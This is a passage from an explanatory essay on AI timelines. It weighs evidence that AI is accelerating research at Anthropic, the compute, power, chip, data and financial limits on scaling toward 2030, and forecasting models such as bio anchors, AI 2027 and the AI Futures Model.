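The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The policy sets it at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with automation by AI as a plausible cause. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. (Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the investigation.)

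In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. The interval from the AECI data runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the company could be above or below 2.

### Why doubling the pace takes more than doubling staff output

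If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra explains this in terms of effective compute, which combines training computation with better algorithms. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the growth in effective compute between an older and a newer model as the factor by which a company would have had to scale up computation to match the newer model using the older model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt.

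Researchers improve the algorithms, but AI models also get better because companies train them on more computers. Let *s* be the share of past progress that came from software, and let *x* be the factor by which software progress has sped up. If training computation grows at the same rate as before, the new overall pace is

(1 − *s*) + *s* × *x*

times the old one. For this to equal 2, *x* has to be 3 if software supplied half of past progress, and 2.5 if it supplied two-thirds. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3.

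Researchers' labour is only one input to better software, because experiments also need computing power. If labour and computing power matter equally, as in the Cobb-Douglas model above, tripling software progress with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. The table shows the same calculation for METR's lower figures, with software supplying between half and two-thirds of past progress.

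| AI's effect on the overall pace | Software progress | Researchers' labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 times |
| 1.7 times (80% of the rise to 1.9) | 2.1 to 2.4 times | 4 to 6 times |
| 1.3 times (80% of the rise to 1.4) | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 2 to 3 times |

By the same formula, doubling the speed of a company's researchers raises the pace of software progress by 41% and the overall pace of progress by only 20 to 30%. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a similar overall speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

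Cotra then goes above the figure in the first row of the table, to roughly 10 times, because several months of faster progress have used up the easier ideas and each new one takes more work. She stresses that this estimate is very uncertain. A tenfold uplift here is as if each researcher had ten days to work for every day that passed. That is stronger than a tenfold workforce, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Kokotajlo's estimate from mid-2026 is far lower, an uplift of about 2 for programmers at AI companies. Both estimates can be right only if AI's help grew enormously within months.

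### What staff and their output suggest

Cotra says Anthropic's staff do informally report an uplift of about 12. They had reported about 4 for Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that an uplift of 4 would mean Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up for employees who did four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. It describes this as very unlikely. But by the arithmetic above, METR's central figures require an uplift of 4 to 6, so the claim has looked less far-fetched since November.

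People are bad at estimating how long they would have taken without AI. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could do all of it. METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind.

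Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, how much more valuable their work was with AI. The median answer was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. When METR asked how much faster they did their tasks, the median answer was 3 times. Part of the gap comes from people using AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the project may gain little from having it.

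Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's own employees, who know its research on how people misjudge AI's help, gave lower estimates than any other group. METR also examined the claims of seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample was also not representative, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

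In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, nevertheless uses the figure to derive an uplift of more than 2x. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, in which case several standard economic models give the same result. That assumption is doubtful when AI writes the code, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

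OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that AI agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, but success varied widely by kind of work. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, as Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). OpenAI still describes humans as central to developing AI.

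If tasks like these made up all of research and failed attempts took no time, the agents would take over 46% of the work. People would do the remaining 54%, so the research would take 54% as long, a speedup of 1.85 times. Checking the results and redoing the failures lowers this figure, but AI also helps people with their remaining tasks, which raises it. The success rates are therefore compatible with a roughly twofold speedup but provide little support for a tenfold one.

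### METR's developer trials

METR also ran an experiment to measure the effect. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had saved them time, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points. This result is a large part of why researchers distrust self-reported speedups.

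The tools have changed a lot since then. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR (2026) judged these results unreliable, mainly because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI had dropped out. More developers refused to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once could not say how long any single task had taken. METR concluded that the true speedup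 was probably larger than its estimate but could not say by how much.

Neither trial contradicts the Anthropic assessment. The developers in the trials used 2025 tools on projects they knew well, while Anthropic's staff now use internal models a year newer. But the second trial revealed that some people won't work without AI, even for a comparison, and this problem gets worse as AI improves.

### Other explanations for the trend

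Without such a comparison, much depends on how one interprets the rise in Anthropic's benchmark scores. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), thinks it may have little to do with AI assistance. OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents, which were still too weak. Anthropic's progress sped up by about as much, but not until late 2025. Perhaps each company got one boost from large-scale training in reasoning, and Anthropic's came later. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this account, since a company that is catching up will speed up more than the field as a whole.

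METR partly agrees, since it also thinks factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. It attributes the current pace mostly to AI, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. OpenAI's scores on Epoch's public index offer some independent support. They rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 174 for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, or 19 points a year, compared with a trend of 14 points a year for the best models since September 2024. OpenAI had switched to reasoning models long before, so a late switch can't explain its recent gain. However, two scores are weak evidence of a trend, and OpenAI may have sped up for other reasons.

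Another possibility is that scores jumped once because Anthropic's Mythos models are larger than its Opus models. A larger model can score higher even if research has not sped up. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once at Mythos and otherwise continued at its old rate, but he thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out because they keep rising faster than the old trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well. Progress would then have accelerated, but by a factor smaller than 1.9.

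Anthropic had a financial motive to exaggerate the speedup, but some evidence counts against hype. The company was preparing for what could be the largest share offering in history, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Yet in August it gave the public the impression of a smaller speedup than its private report supported, and in September its chief executive, Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. According to Mowshowitz, METR's people were not looking for a large effect either, since they had not expected substantial acceleration.

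AI is probably speeding up progress at Anthropic, and more of the evidence fits an overall speedup of 1.3 to 1.7 times than a doubling. Even a 1.3-fold speedup would weaken forecasts that assume a constant rate of progress, and so strengthen the first premise of the critical-window argument.

### Whether the speedup will continue

Lorica writes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, and the assessment has led many people to shorten their timelines. AI at Anthropic cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers told METR of "signs of life".

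One year of faster progress is not enough to tell whether *r* is high enough for the loop to sustain itself, because any large addition to research effort speeds up progress for a while, even when *r* is low. For software to keep improving three times as fast as before, research effort has to keep growing three times as fast as before. Anthropic's human workforce is growing at about its old rate, so unless computing power for experiments grows faster, the uplift from AI has to keep rising to supply the extra growth.

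The surveys differ on whether the uplift from AI is rising fast enough to sustain the pace of progress. In METR's survey, the median worker put the uplift at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 in March 2027. With growth that slow, the pace would probably fall back. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift that tripled from 4 to 12 between spring and autumn 2026. If their reports are anywhere near right, that growth would be more than enough to sustain the pace.

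## Why growth in computing power points to the years before 2030

Researchers need computing power for their experiments, and AI companies have been adding it at a rate that can't last. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in autumn 2026, argues that AGI is most likely to arrive while the computing power and workforce behind AI are growing fastest, as they are now. This makes AGI more likely in the next five years than in the five after, whereas people who don't know when it will arrive tend to treat the two periods as equally likely. The article expects growth to slow somewhere between 2028 and 2032. If AGI has not arrived by then, the chance of it arriving in any given year falls.

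The argument depends on the assumption that AI improves by roughly the same amount each time companies multiply their computation by ten. Going from 10 units to 100 would then help about as much as going from 100 to 1,000, though the second step costs far more. Progress in a given year would therefore depend on the factor by which companies multiply their computation that year.

### An invented example

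Suppose that each tenfold rise in effective compute has a 15% chance of bringing some milestone, provided it hasn't arrived already. (The number is made up.) After *n* tenfold rises the total chance is

1 − 0.85^*n*

Suppose effective compute grows tenfold every year for four years, and then only about doubles each year.

| | First four years | Next four years |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold rises in the period | 4 | 1.2 |
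| Chance in each year, if the milestone has not yet arrived | 15% | just under 5% |
| Percentage points added to the total chance | 48 | 9 |

Had growth stayed at a tenfold rise a year, the second period would have added 25 points.

The pattern doesn't depend on the assumed 15% chance. If each tenfold rise in computing power has a 5% chance of producing transformative AI, the first four years add about 19 percentage points to the total probability and the next four add about 5. Growth rates can therefore show when transformative AI is most likely to arrive, but not whether its arrival in that period is likely. The first premise of the critical-window argument depends on both.

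This pattern assumes that each tenfold rise in computing power is equally likely to produce AGI. Someone who is sure that AGI needs at least six more tenfold rises should not expect it in the first four years. At the slower rate, the sixth rise would not be complete until the eleventh year.

### How fast the inputs are growing

Most of the growth rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives the figure for algorithms, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives the figure for the world's total stock of AI computing power.

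| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computation used to train leading language models | 5 times, since 2020 |
| Cost of training them | 3.5 times |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023 |
| World's total AI computing power | about 3 times, in 2025 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times, since 2023 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | about 3.5 times |

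Budgets grow 3.5-fold a year and chips improve 1.49-fold, which together give 5.2-fold growth and account for the rise in training computation. On a logarithmic scale, budgets contribute about three-quarters of this growth. If budgets stopped growing, training computation would grow only about 1.5-fold a year.

The two speeds in the invented example could come from growth rates like these. Threefold annual growth in computing power and 3.5-fold growth in algorithmic efficiency multiply to about tenfold growth in effective compute, or one order of magnitude a year. If growth in computing power fell to 1.4-fold a year and algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, effective compute would only about double each year, a rise of about 0.3 orders of magnitude.

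Training computation has grown faster than the world's supply of computing power, partly because training runs have become longer. Runs lengthen by about 1.4 times a year and could last a full year by around 2029, with a range of 2026 to 2036, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Few companies would want to train for longer than a year, since the model would be out of date before it was finished. A speaker in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* estimates that if runs stopped getting longer, growth in training computation would fall from 5 times a year to between 2.5 and 3 times.

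Leading companies can also take a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20% of working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadruples every year while the world's triples, a 20% share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their computing power can grow no faster than the industry's.

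Steady progress also needs more and more researchers, and the workforce can't keep growing indefinitely. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in March 2025. 80,000 Hours thinks the supply of talent will last until the end of the decade and probably start to run short in the early 2030s.

### Electricity

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* predicted that electricity would be the first constraint on scaling. It considered a training run of 2 × 10^29 arithmetic operations, about 10,000 times as many as for GPT-4 and 5,000 times as many as for Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch expected chips to be four times as efficient by 2030, simpler arithmetic to double that efficiency, and the run to last three times as long as Llama's. The run would therefore need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. A later paper by Epoch AI and EPRI,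 the power industry's research institute, estimated that the largest runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts.

Epoch thought single sites of up to 5 gigawatts were feasible by 2030, so a training run that needed more power would have to be spread over several sites. A one-gigawatt data centre now takes about two years to build, and a new power station takes three to five years from the decision to build it. The supply available in 2030 therefore depends largely on orders that companies place by about 2027.

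At current chip sales, AI would use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, according to 80,000 Hours. Another tenfold expansion would bring that to 40% or more. However, electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, and companies could afford two or three times today's price. From about 2028, limited power supply is more likely to delay projects than to stop them.

### Chips

Chip production is harder to expand. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the leading AI chips, and until recently it used most of its best production lines for mobile phone chips. AI chip production could therefore grow much faster than chip production as a whole by taking over those lines. AI chips now use about half of them. After one more doubling, growth depends on new factories, which need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

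Even with ASML working at full capacity, world chip production might grow by only 20% a year from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, computing power would grow by about 50% a year. 80,000 Hours estimates that progress that used to take two years would then take three to five, or five to seven if the research workforce also stopped growing quickly.

Larger expansions of computing power also take longer. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but buying tens of thousands takes half a year, and building a new chip factory takes four to five years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated in 2025 that every tenfold rise in a company's computing power adds about a year to the lead time. Investors who want to see returns before paying for the next expansion would have to wait longer each time, which would delay a trillion-dollar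 cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

So far, spending has not slowed in this way. That forecast assumed that OpenAI's stock of computing power would grow 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that spending on computing is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Chip sales may show an early sign of a slowdown, but Epoch AI notes that it is not statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

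### Data

Language models learn first from text, and the supply of text grows slowly. Epoch's 2024 study estimated that companies would have between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens (words or parts of words) to train on by 2030, counting images and video. The low end would support a training run of 6 × 10^28 operations, less than a third of the size Epoch considered feasible based on other constraints.

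Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) is more pessimistic because many models now use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. This design saves computation but needs up to six times as much training text per active parameter. On this estimate, the largest model of 2028 or 2029 would need 1,400 trillion tokens. A company could reach that total by repeating 100 trillion good tokens 14 times, but repeating text more than about five times helps little.

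Companies have partly avoided this limit by training models on problems with checkable answers, which don't require more human text. In 2025, Nesov suspected that such training mostly drew out what a model had already learned from text rather than creating new abilities. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 make that view harder to defend, at least where a computer can check the work. Data is now a more serious limit for messy work, where neither text nor automatic checking provides enough examples.

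### Finance

Nesov also calculated that, at the pace of growth of the early 2020s, the system that trains a leading model would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considered the first figure borderline plausible and the second unrealistic unless AI had by then become a transformative commercial success. Once budgets stop rising, computing power grows only through better chips, by a factor of 1.4 a year. At that rate, repeating the 2,000-fold expansion from 2022 to 2028 would take until about 2050.

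Investors seem to expect something similar. Capital spending by the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, rose from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The consensus forecast is for spending to reach about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then barely grow through 2030.

If spending stopped growing, computing power would keep growing, and its growth would slow only gradually. Suppose that purchases of new computing power have been growing 2.5 times a year and then slow to 1.49 times, the rate at which chips improve. If the old chips keep running, the total stock still grows about 1.9 times in the first year and 1.7 times in the second, and its growth rate gradually approaches 1.5 times a year. This is why Epoch sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029. AI progress would slow later still, because companies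 take time to learn how to use the chips they have. One commenter on Nesov's post guesses that a sharp slowdown in computing power by 2029 would become obvious in AI progress only around 2031 or 2032.

Finance could become a limit as early as 2027 or 2028, chip production from about 2029, and the supply of researchers in the early 2030s. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concluded in 2025 that the main trends could continue to 2030, so the yearly chance of transformative AI could stay at its peak until slightly after the end of the decade.

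### Could automated research replace the lost growth?

Whitfill and colleagues model how slower growth in computing power would delay AI progress. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that better algorithms come only from experiments, which need computing power. The growth rate of the time horizon is then a constant multiple of the growth rate of computing power, so halving one halves the other. Under OpenAI's spending projections, the model predicts that AI can complete month-long tasks with 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years.

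Recent progress doesn't fit this rule well. *METR Time Horizons* points out that time horizons have grown faster since 2024 without faster growth in computing power. On the 3.6-month trend, the horizon passes one month in mid-2027, before any of the limits take effect. A slowdown would then delay only the harder milestones, but these may matter most, since the delays in the model are longest for long tasks and high reliability.

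The model also excludes by assumption the feedback loop in which AI does the research. An appendix adds labour:

growth in algorithms = *k* × [(1 − *a*) × growth in computing power + *a* × growth in research labour]

Here *a* is the importance of labour and *k* is a constant. Suppose that *a* is one half and that computing power and labour have both grown threefold a year. If growth in computing power falls to 1.4-fold a year, labour has to grow more than sixfold a year to keep algorithms improving at the old rate. Labour has to grow about 25-fold a year to also make up for the lost training computation and keep effective compute growing tenfold a year.

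Anthropic's staff reported that uplift tripled over roughly six months, a rate of about ninefold a year. Taken at face value, that would keep algorithms improving at their current pace but would not make up for the lost training computation. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so their numbers would grow more slowly too. AI therefore looks more likely to make up for part of the loss than all of it, unless it gets much better at choosing which experiments to run.

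80,000 Hours thinks the timing depends on whether AI can contribute enough to research before limits on everything else slow progress. It very roughly gives a 40% chance to transformative AI within the next few years, 30% to a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% to all other outcomes, including a world that looks fairly normal for decades. It warns that these estimates can change by 25 percentage points from day to day.

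### Has revenue moved the limit past 2030?

Nesov's exception for a transformative commercial success looks more likely than it did in 2025. Leading AI companies now have annualized revenue of about $100 billion. Their revenue grew threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and 5.5-fold in the first nine months of 2026. Even threefold annual growth would bring it to about $10 trillion around 2030, nearly a tenth of today's world economy.

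Some of the acceleration may be temporary. Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. Their combined revenue grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose, but Anthropic's growth may slow once it can no longer take customers from OpenAI.

Higher revenue eases the financial limit. According to Wiblin, Anthropic's gross margin on serving its models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026, so it can pay for more of its research itself. But he estimates that the data centres built in 2026 must eventually earn about $600 billion a year, and he expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of just over $200 billion by December.

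Extra spending can't quickly increase the supply of lithography machines, however, so it mostly raises prices. The cost of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose 50% in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to produce it grows 3.4-fold. Companies short of computing power have to choose between serving customers and training new models.

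Over several years, trillions in revenue could also expand chip production, since TSMC has invested only about $150 billion in the past five years. But a factory that TSMC orders in 2028 would not open until 2032 or 2033. Even with strong revenue, growth in computing power might therefore slow around 2030 and then pick up again, and the yearly chance of transformative AI would fall and rise with it. Epoch calculates that for growth to continue at fourfold a year, capital spending would have to more than double annually from about $1 trillion, which is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the whole economy.

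### What a fall in investment would do

The expansion increasingly depends on borrowed money. Hyperscalers' capital spending has been growing by about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow has been growing by 23%, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. If those trends continued, capital spending would exceed operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, according to The Next Web (2026).

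In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that AI financing was making the global financial system more vulnerable. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expected the hyperscalers' AI-related bond issues to more than double to over $305 billion in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, November 2026), which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. Share prices had fallen on doubts about AI companies but still looked high on some measures.

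A crash would probably end the fast period sooner. In the invented example, suppose that investment collapses after two years and growth drops to the slower rate at once. The chance of reaching the milestone within four years falls from 48% to 34%, and within eight years from 57% to 46%. Of that 34%, 28 points come from the two years before the crash. In practice the drop would be less abrupt, because existing chips would keep working. Wiblin notes that some AI chips are still in full use six to eight years after they were made.

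The longer-term effect depends on why investment fell. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, named several dangers, including late profits and markets that overvalue AI's returns, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). If profits were merely late, the technology would still be improving and investors could return within a few years. Fast growth would then resume in the 2030s, and the critical window would shift to those years. But if returns disappointed because AI could not do the work investors had paid for, the crash would also suggest that AGI needs more tenfold rises than people thought, and much of the probability of reaching it would shift decades later.

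## Forecasts built from quantitative models

Forecasters used growth in computing power to predict human-level AI long before there were benchmarks worth extrapolating. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain and predicted human-level AI by 2010, a date he later changed to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg (later a co-founder of DeepMind) used similar reasoning to predict it for the late 2020s.

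These forecasters asked when a computer could perform as many operations per second as a brain. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, which is a far larger number. She used several biological anchors, ranging from the computation a human brain performs while growing up to that of all nervous systems over the course of evolution. Other anchors were based on how long a neural network comparable to the brain would have to train. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra weighted the anchors by plausibility and reserved 10% of the weight for the possibility that all of them were far too low. The requirement falls as algorithms improve, while the amount of computation someone can afford rises. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is then roughly the combined weight of the estimates whose required computation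 is affordable by that year.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, credits the report with predicting the current boom but considers its original date no longer plausible. One reason is that algorithms have improved faster than Cotra assumed. Her lifetime anchor had the training requirement halving every three and a half years, whereas a 3.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency halves it in under seven months. A later model by the researcher Tom Davidson, also based on the brain, gave 2040 when it came out. With newer data it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project.

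Cotra also used a demanding definition of transformative AI. It had to be capable of raising world economic growth from 2 or 3% a year to 20 or 30% if people used it wherever it was profitable. Nothing that has happened so far rules out such AI arriving in 2050.

### The model behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI automates coding in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. The race continues in one ending and slows down in the other. The scenario drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander described it as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile, because several authors had later median forecasts.

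The timelines model published alongside the story forecast a superhuman coder. This is a stronger version of the Automated Coder that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the model's two methods took METR's time horizon at 80% success, 15 minutes in early 2025, and extended it until it reached a length that the forecaster thought would be enough. The first doubling took 4.5 months. In a little under half of the simulations, each doubling then took 10% less time than the one before, which makes the curve superexponential. Infinitely many doublings would take

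4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months,

so the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028, however short it was at the start.

The shape of the curve matters more than it may seem. One forecaster thought a horizon of 1.5 months of work would be enough for a superhuman coder, and another thought it would take ten years. On the superexponential curve these thresholds are less than eight months apart. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, they are 28 months apart. (Both figures leave out the help that AI gives to research, which the model added separately.)

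### What titotal found

In June 2025 a pseudonymous physicist, titotal, published a long critique of the model and its code, focusing mainly on the superexponential curve. Titotal pointed out that a starting horizon of one nanosecond would become infinite on the same date as one of 15 minutes, and that the model fixed the 10% figure without allowing for uncertainty. Running the calculation backwards also implied that AI research was already going about 66% faster than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had put the speedup at 3 to 30%.

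The presentation also had problems. The second method, which the forecasters preferred, began with a curve fitted to scores on a benchmark of AI research tasks, but the simulation used dates they had chosen by judgement. A graph they shared to illustrate their forecast had not come from the model.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts several of these points. A bug in how the code estimated AI's help with research before the arrival of a superhuman coder had made the median nine months too early. Fixing all the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, plus a few smaller ones, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 on Lifland's parameters. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group paid each critic $500.

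It kept the superexponential curve and now thinks it should have given that curve more weight. Because METR measures tasks in human time, an AI that did better than people at every length would have an infinite horizon, and it could get there with a finite amount of computation only if the doublings speed up. It had been less sure in its original write-up, which noted that METR scores AI on whether it succeeds rather than on whether it beats a human, so the horizon stays finite if success always becomes rarer on longer tasks. Titotal thought an infinite horizon unreasonable in any case, since it would mean completing tasks that would take a person forever. Even if the horizon can become infinite, the argument shows only that the doublings speed up at some point, not that they were already speeding up when the horizon was 15 minutes.

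The two sides also disagree about whether such models are worth building. Titotal drew six curves that each arguably fit the data, with dates ranging from within a year to never. He declined to offer a forecast and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The modelers liked the six curves but replied that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. A student who decides to go to law school, for example, is betting that AGI won't arrive soon, even without putting a number on it. They also argued that a plan for extreme uncertainty has to work if timelines are short. Their reply gives good reason to take 2027 seriously as a possibility, but it doesn't show that the model's 55% was better than a guess.

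### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced its old method with the AI Futures Model. The new model still extrapolates METR's time horizon, but against effective compute instead of calendar time. The forecast dates move later if companies buy chips or hire researchers more slowly, and earlier if AI speeds up research. The group runs the model many times, drawing the uncertain quantities for each run from ranges a forecaster has chosen.

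After the Automated Coder milestone, the model tracks improvements in AI's research taste. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, but useful ideas also become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger. In the median case, if taste alone were improving, each doubling of AI's uplift would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get faster, which is the condition for an explosion without more computing power.

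With Lifland's median values, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the superexponential version of the old model. Very little of the change came from new evidence about AI. About two of the five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The old model overestimated this speedup and didn't account for software gains getting harder to find. Updated estimates of various quantities, slower expected growth in computing power and staff, and the need for computing power to run experiments each added about a year.

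The forecasters then adjusted the results by hand. The model's median for the Automated Coder on Lifland's settings was late 2030, but Lifland moved it to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages. Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the range on both sides. He noted in a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project blog that his forecast for coding had moved less, from about 2027 to 2029. He also tested the model with a steady doubling time. With everything else unchanged, this moved his date for the Automated Coder to 2034, but a steady doubling time of four months, close to the recent trend, gave 2030.

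### Back toward earlier dates

Three months later, the same two forecasters had moved most of the way back to their earlier forecasts, for reasons given in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). METR's revised measurements and the latest models showed faster growth, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. After seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do, Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

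| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | about 2027 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 | after 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last two rows concern a harder milestone than the ones above them, so the forecasts have shortened by more than the dates suggest.

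Such forecasts have erred in both directions. Critics found bugs that had made the *AI 2027* forecast too fast. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, and gave an 80% chance that it would stay below about 40 hours. By early March, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

### How AI 2027 has fared

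A scenario with dates and numbers can be checked as it goes along. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared each measure's actual growth with the growth they had predicted. In February they put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. The parts varied a lot:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, the story had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and it reached 74.5%.
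- OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months late.
- METR's horizon kept up with a typical run of the original model at the scenario's speed, but grew only 66% as fast as the curve on the mistaken graph.
- AI's uplift to research was far behind, mainly because the authors had since decided that it was much lower in early 2025 than they had thought.

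Further data raised the overall figure to about 75% in July and to 70–90% in August. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

The scenario's political predictions have been less accurate than its technological ones. In the story, by mid-2026 the Chinese government was bringing China's AI companies together and concentrating computing power in a single project, but the authors see no sign of this. The leading company in the story had also secured its systems against criminal groups and insiders by then, which the authors think Anthropic and OpenAI have not done. They do think the story's gap of about six months between the leading American and Chinese models is roughly right.

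The headline figure of 65% is a self-assessment that averages over categories. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%. Revenue and benchmark scores are easy to measure but are weak evidence of when AI can take over research. Uplift is more direct evidence, and it was one of the measures furthest behind the predictions.

### Extrapolating uplift

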